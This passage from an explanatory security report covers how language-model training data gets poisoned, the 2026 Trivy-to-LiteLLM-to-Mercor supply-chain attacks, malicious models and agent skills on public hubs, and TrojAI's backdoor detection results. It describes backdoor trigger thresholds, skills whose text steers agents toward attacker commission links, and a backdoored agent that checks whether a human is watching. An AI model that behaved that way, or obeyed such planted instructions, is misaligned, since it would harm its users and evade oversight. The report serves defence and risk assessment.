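The $60 covers only the domains and is based on prices and a dataset from several years ago. The attack works only if developers download the material again after the list is published. Many datasets for language models instead store the text that a crawler collected. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl, the public web archive, supplies 97% of the documents in one recent dataset and all of those in two others. Buying an expired domain does not change pages already in the archive, though it may affect pages archived later. Publishers of lists can also add a checksum for each picture so that developers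 can tell if it has changed.

Meanwhile, the number of documents an attacker needs to poison appears to have fallen. In Souly's largest dataset, 0.01% would be about 15,000 documents, sixty times as many as the gibberish backdoor required.

Graf and colleagues estimated how hard it would be to get text into a dataset by commenting on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the archived pages they sampled. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters of an openly published training pipeline. Multiplying these rates gives each page about a 0.13% chance of carrying a planted comment into the dataset, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages would have to try about 190,000. The researchers consider this feasible with automated commenting. At an illustrative price of a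 tenth of a cent per attempt, the total would be $190.

An attacker who picked only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 attempts, though some sites require an account or block bots. Paid advertisements do not work, because the crawler does not collect their text.

But these sums combine results that are not quite comparable. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments are enough to plant a backdoor. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training, and when Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed the gibberish attack.

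### Who would want to poison a model

In the refund fraud, an attacker learns within minutes whether a lie has worked and can repeat it. Poisoning training data lowers p in the attacker's profit formula, because the data may never reach the model. It also delays B, and it keeps n small because the attacker may get only one chance with each new model. These disadvantages affect some attackers more than others.

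**Artists and anti-AI activists** mostly want to protect their work or make a point. The Conversation's article describes Glaze and Nightshade, which artists use to make their pictures useless or harmful as training data. Other activists want to damage models in general. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, tries to feed corrupted data to AI companies' crawlers. Its members work for major US AI companies, according to a source cited by Futurism. A Reddit group on poisoning, started the same month, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

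The 250-document result is of little help to activists. A backdoor annoys nobody until it is triggered, so the trigger would have to be a common phrase, and general damage requires a sizeable share of the data. Activists also cannot tell what effect they have had. In its best-known success, the Reddit group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, but search summaries draw on live pages, so this does not show that the group affected any training data. The same goes for the journalist's hot-dog story, which chatbots repeated within 24 hours. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier on Security, 2026) presents it as poisoned training data, but a day is far too short for developers to have trained new models on it. Still, activists who value the protest itself benefit immediately, so futility deters them less than it would a thief.

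**Competitors** could gain sales if a model came to prefer their brand, or could try to make it produce nonsense about a rival's. They would have to wait for the next model, and questioning it would not show whether their text or someone else's had produced the answer. The preference Graf planted with a thousandth of the whole dataset amounted to 2.6 points after fine-tuning. A marketing department would do better to hire the Chinese providers in the previous section. They charge about $520 for articles that assistants may repeat within days, and the client can check the result.

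**Fraudsters** have better reasons to poison a fraud detector. Its owner may retrain it every few weeks, and the fraudster can test it by placing an order. Suppose a ring places 1,000 honest orders of an unusual kind and loses $5 on each when it resells the goods. The retailer's detector may learn that such orders are safe. If the chance of this is 50%, and the ring can then place 500 orders with stolen cards at a gain of $40 each, the expected profit is $5,000. These figures are invented, and the refund fraud earned more, $18,500, without the wait. But the ring can stop after a single test order if the detector has not changed, while someone poisoning a language model usually cannot. As with the refund fraud, successful cases would rarely become public.

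**States** have the most patience and can accept uncertain results. They may want to influence opinion or, with a backdoor like Hu's, get into the computers of a chosen company. Their success depends heavily on luck and web design, as the Pravda network's pages in Common Crawl, described in the previous section, show. According to DFRLab, Pravda's sites are easy to collect because they give crawlers a directory of their pages. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, built many of its sites so that the text loads only when a browser runs a script. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it stored empty pages. But Glassbridge's sites also carried plain press releases, and an older Meta model could complete one of them almost word for word. A state can check for its own text in the same way on models published in raw form, but most commercial chatbots don't allow this test.

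**Insiders at labelling firms** can change the data directly. If they can write one poisoned example a minute, the 1,000 that usually sufficed in *SilentCall* would take less than 17 hours. They may act for a bribe or out of anger at an employer. A bribed insider is paid straight away but may never learn whether the customer used the data, while the fraudster who paid the bribe can test the detector. Insiders also run a greater risk of punishment than anonymous commenters, because the firm can often trace a label to the person who made it. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of infiltrating contractors much less than that of poisoning the web.

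Poisoning may therefore be rare even though it takes few resources, because most people who could do it have a quicker way to get the same thing. This is an inference from incentives, and poor detection would also explain the lack of reported cases. For example, general capability tests did not reveal Hu's backdoor.

No outsider is publicly confirmed to have planted a working backdoor in a commercial language model through its pretraining data. The closest case is DFRLab's evidence that state propaganda reached a Meta model, which doesn't show an intent to poison it. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026 for a more elaborate attack, in which a dormant instruction later makes many agents destroy data. Parts of this attack had happened separately, but Matsuoka found no public record of the complete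 attack.

### Defences and how well they work

Provenance records state where each piece of data came from, when the developer collected it and who could have changed it. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages on which strangers can post without an account, or removing comments before training. Removing comments would prevent attacks through them but also lose some useful text. The researchers did not test either measure. Records also help after an attack. If they show which employee of the labelling firm produced each label, the retailer can drop one person's work and retrain the detector on the rest.

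Filtering has more evidence behind it, some of it discouraging. The filters in Graf's simulation removed about 94% of the pages with planted comments, but for ordinary reasons such as language and quality. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2% compared with 5.5%. The filters score whole documents, so a false claim is more likely to pass if it appears under a good article. Rewriting the text with a model removed gibberish but left about two-thirds of the false claims intact.

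Filters also need to catch nearly every poisoned document. One that removed 99% of Hu's 500,000 documents would leave 5,000, twice as many as in the experiment where the backdoor still worked occasionally. An attacker who needs 250 documents could plant 25,000 and expect enough to get past such a filter, though so many similar texts might be easier to spot.

Small datasets are easier to filter. *GradSentry* (2026) describes a filter that examines how each fine-tuning example would change the model. In tests on four datasets, it caught every poisoned example, even when the attacker knew how the filter worked. However, a tenth of the examples were poisoned, so the tests don't show how well the filter would work if only 1% were, such as a thousand among 100,000.

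Developers can also hold back new data until they have had time to check it. Graf and colleagues propose comparing copies of a page from different dates and treating newly added comments as riskier. A similar check on whole sites might have flagged the sudden growth of Pravda's English-language pages in the archive. The retailer could keep recent orders out of its training data until cardholders have had time to dispute them. Waiting does little against a state that leaves its pages up for years, and it makes the model less current.

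In a label audit, the buyer has somebody else relabel a random sample. If 1% of the labels are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At 0.25%, the chance is 53%. The auditor still has to tell deliberate errors from accidental ones, and a pattern of errors by one person or in one kind of order is stronger evidence of tampering than a single mistake.

An audit can miss an attack that needs very few false labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* defines a model's robustness as the smallest number of changed training labels that would alter a given decision. If five false labels among 100,000 are enough, a random sample of 300 has a 1.5% chance of including one. An audit would also find nothing wrong with the fraud ring's 1,000 honest orders, because their labels are correct.

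Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent is about to do than to guarantee clean data. They suggest limiting an agent's permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands. The retailer's cap on refunds likewise limits the loss, whether a customer has deceived the agent or tampered with its training data.

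## Software packages and outside suppliers

An attacker who slips malicious code into a popular software package can collect passwords the same day, without the long wait involved in poisoning a language model. Many businesses install the retailer's gateway, which is one of these popular packages, and few read the code of each new release.

### One break-in, many victims

An attacker who takes over a shared package pays the fixed cost F in the profit formula only once, and every business that installs the next release counts as an attempt. The cost per attempt, c, is close to zero because the victims' own computers download the malicious code.

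Suppose, using invented figures, that taking over a package costs $100,000 in skilled work and that the average business that installs the bad release has keys worth $200 to the thief. The attacker breaks even at 500 businesses and profits by $140,000 at 1,200. With 1,200 victims, the cost per victim is about $83, compared with $10,000 for the targeted attack on a single company described earlier.

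However, the thief cannot choose who installs the release, and a package that reaches thousands of businesses also reaches people who look for malware. Stolen keys lose their value when their owners replace them, so a thief who steals many has to sort and use them quickly. Criminals seem to deal with this by dividing the work. TeamPCP, the group behind most of the attacks in this section, steals credentials. It has publicly said that it wants ransomware and extortion groups as partners, according to a report cited by Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The security company Akamai (2026) reports that one ransomware group, Vect, has announced such a partnership.

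### How a release reaches its users

The developers of an open-source package usually keep its code in a public repository on GitHub. When they publish a new version, an automated pipeline tests the code, scans it for known flaws, bundles it into a file and uploads the file to an index. The main index for Python software is the Python Package Index (PyPI). To upload the file, the pipeline uses a token, which works like a password for programs.

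Anyone who steals the token used to publish a package can upload a file that differs from the public code, and people who read the repository will see nothing wrong. PyPI cannot inspect everything in advance. Its *Incident Report* (2026) gives a figure of 700–800 new projects a day, and the staff rely on users and outside researchers to report malware.

An installer looks up a package by name in the index. If the user has pinned the package to an exact version, the installer fetches that version. Otherwise it usually fetches the newest. It then fetches the package's dependencies, so a business may run software that nobody there has heard of. Many companies rebuild their programs automatically, and each rebuild can bring in a new release without anyone deciding to update.

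AI tools attract thieves because they often hold many keys. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway like the retailer's, connects programs to models from many companies, so it needs a key for each. The machines that run it often hold passwords for databases and cloud accounts as well. LiteLLM sits between developers and nearly every major language model, according to the security company Trend Micro, and software ranging from simple scripts to coding agents installs it as a dependency. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), on Mozilla.ai's blog, puts its downloads at over 95 million a month.

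### Trivy: the scanner

In March 2026, attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Developers run Trivy inside their pipelines, where it may be able to read the pipelines' secrets.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first break-in to late February. The attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub pipeline and took a privileged token. Trivy's team disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but missed some, so the attackers kept access.

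On March 19, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also tampered with two add-ons that GitHub users install to run the scanner. Developers refer to a version of an add-on by its tag, a label that points to one recorded state of the code. Whoever controls the repository can move a tag, and the attackers moved 76 of the main add-on's 77 tags to their own code. A pipeline that had used the same tag for years then ran the attackers' code, even though nobody had changed the pipeline.

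To hide this, the attackers copied the author's name, the dates and the description from each original version. Roughly the first half of their 204-line script stole credentials, and the second half was the real scanning code, so the scan finished normally and gave the expected results.

Aqua Security reports that Trivy's team contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, some three hours after it began. But according to its list of affected downloads, the main add-on was exposed until 05:40 the next morning, about twelve hours, so the longer period is the safer one to use when checking old records. The attackers returned on March 22 with two more malicious versions, and they also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. The malicious code contains the name "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua Security says this could be a false flag but finds the attribution to TeamPCP plausible because the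 group had used similar tools before.

### LiteLLM: the gateway

LiteLLM's pipeline ran the scanner Trivy as a safety check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, believe that during a scan, a malicious version of Trivy copied their passwords for publishing new releases. They blame three weaknesses. They had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, and the publishing passwords were long-lived. Every step of the pipeline also shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets it did not need.

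On March 24, the attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM directly to the index, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, dates version 1.82.7 to 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 to 10:52. The code on GitHub did not contain the malware. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), it looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to servers, and environment variables, which are settings where programs often keep their model keys. It sent these to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Akamai found the same credential stealer in the Trivy attack, so the attackers do not seem to have built anything specifically for AI companies.

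LiteLLM at first suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, but later reports by Dholakia and Jaff and by PyPI point to a stolen token. The attackers may well have had more than that token. FutureSearch reports that the project owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned", which a PyPI upload token would not allow, and that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

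The theft was discovered because of a bug in the malware. According to Trend Micro, the malware kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without the bug, the theft might have continued for much longer.

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, and much of the press repeated this. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when it blocked downloads. PyPI's figure is more reliable, because it runs the index and because the first report arrived only after 1 hour and 19 minutes. LiteLLM warns anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00, by which time the files were permanently gone. A business that wants to know whether it was hit should check that whole period.

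Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. The number of victims is much smaller, since one company's automatic builds may download a package hundreds of times. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or some 258,000 over the same period, so about 46% of installations were not pinned to an older version and took the newest one. Users who had pinned an older version were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official ready-made server image, because its developers had pinned the dependencies.

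Three days later, the same campaign reached the package of Telnyx, a phone and messaging service, and the malicious versions were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI describes a cycle in which thieves infect a package, collect tokens from the developers who install it, and use those tokens to infect other packages. The cycle continues as long as the thieves keep finding useful tokens.

### Mercor: the supplier of training data

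Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It was the first organisation to publicly confirm being a victim of the campaign, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security threats. By then the extortion gang Lapsus$ had said it had Mercor's data.

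Accounts of the breach carry different dates because the press reported it on March 31 and Mercor notified most of the affected people only in late June. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts dated June 25, dates the intrusion to March 24–30. The intruder therefore still had access six days after PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM versions, probably because stolen credentials keep working until somebody replaces them, even after the malware is gone. The letter also calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which describes Trivy instead.

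Much of what people have written about the breach comes from the thieves or from people suing Mercor:

| Question | Mercor's account | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| How did the intruder get in? | Through the LiteLLM malware | Lapsus$ has the data, but how it got them is unclear |
| How much did the intruder take? | Some data, amount not stated | Up to 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code (Lapsus$) |
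| How many people did it affect? | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | More than 40,000 (a lawsuit) |
| Did it expose customers' data? | To a "very limited" extent | Training datasets and details of secret projects (unconfirmed reports) |

According to Nolan, Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make it likely that the gang has some of Mercor's data, but they do not confirm its claim of 4 terabytes. An extortionist has reason to exaggerate, and Mercor has reason to understate the breach. The two accounts of the number of people are compatible, because 40,000 is 0.8% of five million, which a company might well call a very limited subset.

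For Mercor's customers, the most serious risk from the breach was exposure of their training methods. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) calls these perhaps the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Instructions to contractors can show a rival what a developer is trying to teach its model and how it judges the answers. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI kept its projects running and investigated whether its data had leaked.

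Mercor (2026) later announced that all frontier labs, the developers of the most advanced models, had increased their work with it. But Meta has since ended its work with Mercor, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Both statements can be true only if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

Contractors began to sue on April 1, a day after the first press report. HR Dive found at least four class actions in one California federal court that month. The plaintiffs accuse Mercor of negligence and want it to cover their costs of guarding against fraud, among other things. Hausfeld, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, warns of identity theft and misuse of biometric data in *Mercor Data Breach*. Mercor says it has found no fraudulent use.

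Some suits also allege that Mercor monitored its contractors' computers, shared what it found with clients and trained AI on recorded job interviews without proper disclosure. Mercor denies this and calls the claims speculative. Whatever the courts decide, the case is an example of an attack that does more damage than the attacker gains. Mercor has lost a large customer, faces several lawsuits and is paying for two years of credit monitoring, none of which brings the thieves any money.

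### Four steps from the entry to the payoff

The attackers got into Mercor through software and took data. The entry and payoff layers change at each step of the chain:

| Victim | Entry layer | Payoff layer |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Supply chain, through Trivy | Supply chain: the power to publish LiteLLM releases |
| Mercor | Supply chain, through LiteLLM | Data: personal records and perhaps training data |
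| Mercor's customers | Supply chain, through Mercor | Data: any training material held by Mercor |
| The retailer, had it installed 1.82.8 | Supply chain, through its gateway | Any layer: model keys, customers' messages or refunds |

Trivy itself is harder to place. Its attackers exploited a mistake in the project's own pipeline, and replacing a supplier would not have helped.

A fault in Trivy's pipeline put the data of Mercor's customers at risk, even if they had installed neither Trivy nor LiteLLM themselves. The risk reached them through Trivy's developers, LiteLLM and Mercor, so a company that lists only the software it installs would miss it. The retailer could be exposed in the same way through the company that sells it fraud labels, which holds records of the retailer's transactions and has its own software suppliers.

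### Shai-Hulud and what a signature proves

Developers can sign their releases. A signature is a code computed from a file with a secret key. Anyone can use it to check that the holder of the key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A build attestation is a signed statement of which pipeline built the file and from which source code.

Attestations would have helped LiteLLM's users. The attackers had a token but uploaded their files outside the official pipeline, so a missing attestation could have revealed the attack. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, a system in which the index accepts uploads from a named pipeline and issues it a short-lived token. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted it after the attacks.

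An attestation is less helpful if the attacker controls the pipeline. On March 19, attackers used one of Trivy's service accounts, which are accounts for programs, to start the project's real release process. That process built the malicious version, so any signature it added would have been genuine.

Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It first appeared in September 2025 on npm, the main index for JavaScript software, where it infected over 500 packages, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The worm stole publishing credentials from developers who had installed an infected package, then used them to infect the developers' own packages.

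Attackers ran new Shai-Hulud campaigns in 2026. In May they hit TanStack, a set of popular tools for building websites, and the French model developer Mistral AI, and reached devices belonging to OpenAI staff. In October they hit Tensorlake, which sells infrastructure for AI agents. Some malicious releases in these campaigns carried valid build attestations, which can happen when the attackers' code gets into a project's own pipeline and the pipeline builds and signs the infected release as usual. The attestation correctly identifies the pipeline that built the file, but it does not show that the code is harmless or that the developers intended to publish it.

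GitHub's labels can also mislead. The site showed an "Immutable" badge beside the Trivy tags that the attackers had moved. Aqua Security suspects that the attackers locked their own versions in place, which would mean the badge was accurate even though the code was malicious.

A signature therefore helps mainly against someone who has stolen a password or altered a file after its release. PyPI also suggests that projects on GitHub require a person to approve each release. An attacker who controls the pipeline would then still have to get into the approver's account or fool the approver.

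### Which controls would have worked

The Australian Signals Directorate's 2025 guidance and a 2026 guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, together cover five kinds of control: component inventories, pinning, delayed updates, short-lived credentials and supplier checks. The attacks of 2026 give a rough idea of how well each works.

| Control | Trivy to LiteLLM | LiteLLM to Mercor and others | Shai-Hulud releases from a project's own pipeline |
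|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | No, but faster clean-up | No, but faster clean-up | No, but faster clean-up |
| Pinning | Yes, if to an exact file or commit | Yes | Yes, for users who had pinned an earlier version |
| Three-day delay | Probably | Yes | Only if somebody noticed within three days |
| Short-lived credentials | Probably | No, but a shorter intrusion | No |
| Supplier checks | Unlikely | Unlikely, but less data to steal | Unlikely |

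A software inventory lists every component and its version, including the dependencies of dependencies. It lets a company find out in minutes whether it ever installed LiteLLM 1.82.7, though it doesn't block attacks. Without one, staff have to search old build records, and LiteLLM published scripts to help. Many victims may not have known that they used LiteLLM, because another package had brought it in. A list of credentials is just as useful. Trivy's team replaced its keys on March 1 but overlooked some, which gave the attackers another chance less than three weeks later.

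Pinning has the best evidence behind it, since about half of LiteLLM's installations escaped the malware that way. But a developer who had pinned Trivy's add-on to a version tag was still vulnerable, because the attackers moved the tags. Aqua Security recommends pinning to a commit, which identifies one exact state of the code. For Python packages, PyPI recommends a lock file, which records each version along with its checksum. If a developer pins only the version number, someone with a stolen token could still add a new malicious file to that release. Nobody is known to have done so, but PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI post quoted by Willison (2026).

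A pinned package also stops receiving security fixes until somebody updates it. Most companies therefore need to update regularly but not immediately. PyPI suggests setting the installer to ignore recent releases, such as those less than three days old. The malicious releases of LiteLLM, Telnyx and Trivy (0.69.4) were gone within four hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. Aqua Security credits a similar delay, along with a security review, for keeping the malicious Trivy release out of its paid products.

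The delay would not have protected users of Trivy's altered add-on. They were using an old version number, and the attackers had forged the dates to match it. Waiting also relies on others to find the problem first. If the LiteLLM malware had not crashed machines, three days might have been too short, and an attacker could write code that does nothing for a week. The delay would still stop many attacks, because researchers scan new releases without waiting for a crash.

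The main drawback of waiting is that known flaws stay open longer. VulnCheck found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation, which suggests that a three-day delay rarely matters, but attackers exploit some flaws immediately. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security fixes by default. This is a sensible compromise, although it would let through a malicious release labelled as a security fix.

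Stolen credentials are less useful to attackers if they expire quickly. LiteLLM's publishing passwords did not expire, so the attackers could use them at any time. With tokens that expired within minutes, they would have had to act while the malicious scanner was still running. That would have been harder but still possible, because a program in the same environment might request its own token. LiteLLM has therefore also begun to separate the scanner from the step that publishes releases. This separation would probably have stopped the attack even with passwords that never expired, because the scanner could not have read them.

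Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required two-factor authentication for everyone who publishes packages. This did not help, because a program with a stolen token does not need a second proof of identity.

Supplier checks are the least effective of the five at preventing such attacks. A customer's questionnaire is unlikely to have asked Mercor whether it pinned LiteLLM, and someone would also have had to ask LiteLLM a similar question about Trivy. Free packages seldom come with a contract or anyone obliged to answer questions. Customers have more influence over how much data a supplier holds. Mercor says the breach exposed little customer information because many customers have its experts work on the customers' own platforms. This is Mercor's own account, but the reasoning is sound because thieves cannot copy data from a supplier that never held it.

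The retailer could apply this to its labelling company by sending transactions without customers' names or addresses and requiring the company to delete the transactions after labelling. It could also ask for notice of any breach within a few days. Mercor emailed its experts about an incident in early April, but the letter telling people which of their data the intruder had taken came 87 days after the intrusion ended.

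For the gateway, pinning with checksums and a short delay would take the retailer little effort and would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM. The retailer could also give the gateway only the keys it needs and set a spending limit on each. If a malicious release got through, the thief would then get fewer keys and could spend only a limited amount with each.

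## Models and plug-ins downloaded from public hubs

The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM first had to steal a token for publishing it. Publishing something new under a convincing name and waiting for people to download it is easier. Public hubs for AI models and agent plug-ins suit this approach because strangers can publish there with few checks, and many users are accustomed to running unfamiliar files.

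### What comes with a download

Suppose the retailer wants to replace its fraud detector with a free model from Hugging Face. The download is a folder that may contain four kinds of material:

- Weights are only numbers, and a file format that stores nothing else cannot run code. But Python's older "pickle" format can also hold instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the file.
- Loader code assembles the model and starts it. It is an ordinary program and can do anything that the person running it can do.
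- Adapters are small sets of extra weights that adjust a larger model to a new task. They carry the same risks as weights.
- The description page, or model card, runs nothing itself, but it can persuade a reader to run something.

An agent plug-in, often called a skill, usually contains a settings file and a text file of instructions, and sometimes scripts. The scripts can run code, as a loader can. The text is also dangerous because the agent may carry out a command in it. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a skill has the same authority as the agent. A malicious skill can therefore act through any account the agent is logged in to.

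### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds and removes personal information in text. By May 7 an imitation called Open-OSS/privacy-filter had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The security company HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the publisher had copied OpenAI's description page almost word for word, including a link to a genuine OpenAI document, but had added an instruction to run a script.

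The script printed fake training output to look like a normal loader. Meanwhile, a function named to look like a file check fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The command downloaded another script, which requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore certain files and launched a password stealer. The stealer collected browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord accounts and server logins, and took screenshots. The attack worked only on Windows, and the stealer was not set to run again after a restart, presumably because a thief needs to copy the passwords only once.

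Hugging Face's counters showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes for the repository in under 18 hours, and HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns, such as a first and last name followed by digits, so a program probably created them. The evidence that the downloads were inflated is weaker, though a program can easily download a file repeatedly. Nobody has published the number of victims, and the download count is not a reliable estimate of it.

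Faking popularity is an easy way to attract real users, because it can move a repository up the trending list. The attackers may have made several attempts before this one succeeded. HiddenLayer found six repositories under another account, uploaded on April 24, with nearly identical loaders and names similar to those of popular models. All of them fetched their command from the same outside page, so the attackers could change the malware without editing any repository.

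One of the servers had also hosted a program connected to a malicious npm package. According to The Hacker News (2026), the package delivered a remote-control tool that only Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group, is known to use. HiddenLayer says the two campaigns are possibly linked, and that caution seems about right, since criminals may share or rent servers.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026, and ClawHub is its plug-in site. When the attacks began, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy.

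Most of the malicious skills had a professional-looking description with a "prerequisites" section that told the user to install a helper program. On Windows, the helper came in a password-protected archive, which scanners could not look inside. Mac users had to paste in a command that installed Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords, wallets and files. Criminals rent it out for $500–1,000 a month, according to *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) by Koi, the security company that exposed the campaign. If each victim's data were worth $50, an invented figure, a thief who paid $1,000 would break even at 20 victims.

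A few skills were subtler. Two for the betting site Polymarket contained working code, but searching for a market also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. A weather skill sent out the file where OpenClaw stores its keys for paid AI services.

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. Koi audited the whole site and later updated its count, while Antiy searched the site's history. Bitdefender, another security company, gave a percentage, which Unit 42 quotes. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, found far fewer malicious skills.

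| Source | Malicious skills | Total examined | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 341 | 2,857 | Skills on the site around February 1 |
| Koi, update of February 16 | 824 | Over 10,700 | All its findings so far |
| Antiy | At least 1,184 | Not given | Packages ever on the site, up to February 5 |
| Bitdefender | About 17% | Not given | Skills it analysed in the first few weeks |
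| *ClawdPwned* | 49 | 2,556 | Skills judged "likely malicious" |

The sources' figures differ partly because ClawHub was growing quickly. It had fewer than 2,000 skills in January and nearly 50,000 by April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). ClawHub was also removing malicious skills, which disappeared from the current listings but stayed in Antiy's total. The academic audit may have used a stricter definition or looked at the site after a clean-up. Dividing one source's count by another's total therefore gives meaningless percentages. Antiy's 1,184 malicious skills would be 34% of the 3,498 skills left after the February clean-up, or 2.4% of the 50,000 that Tencent scanned.

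The counts are also a poor guide to how many attackers or victims there were. Two accounts published 1,067 of the 1,184 packages Antiy counted, and Koi traced 335 of its 341 to a single campaign. Publishing another copy costs almost nothing. The 60 skills from one account had 14,285 downloads, or about 238 each, but some of those users must have ignored the fake prerequisites. At $50 per victim, the thief would still need only about one victim per 700 downloads to pay for the month.

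ClawHub then began screening skills with a scanner called ClawScan and with VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two used the prerequisites trick again. Another hid its malware in a file with 22 MB of filler, because many scanners skip very large files.

The remaining two skills contained no malware in the usual sense. One, money-radar, posed as a financial adviser and told the agent to recommend about 60 products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the products at any time. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency for a new token, which its operator bought first at the lowest price. In both cases the attacker enters through the supply-chain layer and gains in the business layer. An antivirus program is unlikely to flag a commission link.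 Unit 42's employer sells protection against such skills, including Koi's products, so it has some commercial interest in finding them.

### Why thieves choose malware over backdoors

Someone who uploads a model could train a backdoor into its weights instead of attacking the downloader's computer. This is easier than poisoning someone else's training data, because the uploader controls the training.

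Cost is probably not what deters thieves from planting backdoors in models. An attacker can download a free model, fine-tune it on a thousand or so poisoned examples and upload it again. Researchers have shown this is feasible by uploading a tampered model, PoisonGPT, under a misleading name. Renting a password stealer for $1,000 is also cheap and takes less skill.

The two attacks differ much more in how soon the attacker profits. A password stealer collects something valuable within minutes from almost any Windows computer, whatever the victim wanted the model for. A backdoor in a fraud detector earns nothing until somebody places an order that contains the trigger. The attacker would have to find out which shops use the model, and a shop might retrain or replace it before the attacker can use the backdoor.

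The first malicious skill appeared on ClawHub on January 27, and Koi exposed the campaign five days later. Being exposed that quickly matters little to a thief who has already copied the passwords. A backdoor is much harder to detect and might go unnoticed for years, which would suit a government willing to wait.

In the attacks recorded so far, attackers have chosen malware. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, reports that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", while models that carry malicious code are. Reese and colleagues also ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks, but the detectors do badly on some language models and could have missed a backdoor there.

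Agents could change attackers' incentives. If a model can run commands, a backdoor in its weights can install a password stealer by itself, as Hu and colleagues showed in the experiment described earlier. Reese and colleagues mention a proof of concept in which a backdoored agent first judged whether a human was watching. A thief could then make money almost as quickly as with ordinary malware, while leaving much less for a scanner to find.

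### How well TrojAI could detect backdoors

TrojAI started in 2020. Its testers trained collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted programs to tell them apart without seeing the test models. The early tests focused on cross-entropy, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. TrojAI later gave equal attention to the AUC, the chance that a program rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

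The teams settled on two methods. One is weight analysis, in which a program learns from many example models how clean and backdoored weights differ. For instance, a backdoored image classifier has to assign almost any picture with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class, so the weights leading to that class may have an unusually large sum. The method is fast, but it needs many comparable models and gives only a probability that a model is backdoored. One version had an AUC of 0.96 in one test on object-detection models and 0.52 in another.

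Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that pushes the model towards one answer every time. If a tiny patch makes a classifier label every road sign as a speed limit, the patch is probably a trigger. This method takes far more computing, but it gives the buyer a candidate trigger to inspect. It works badly if the trigger is complex, such as the general subject of a conversation.

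| Models tested | Date | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment classifiers | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Question answering | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Network-traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |
| Large language models | October 2024 | Below 0.6 |

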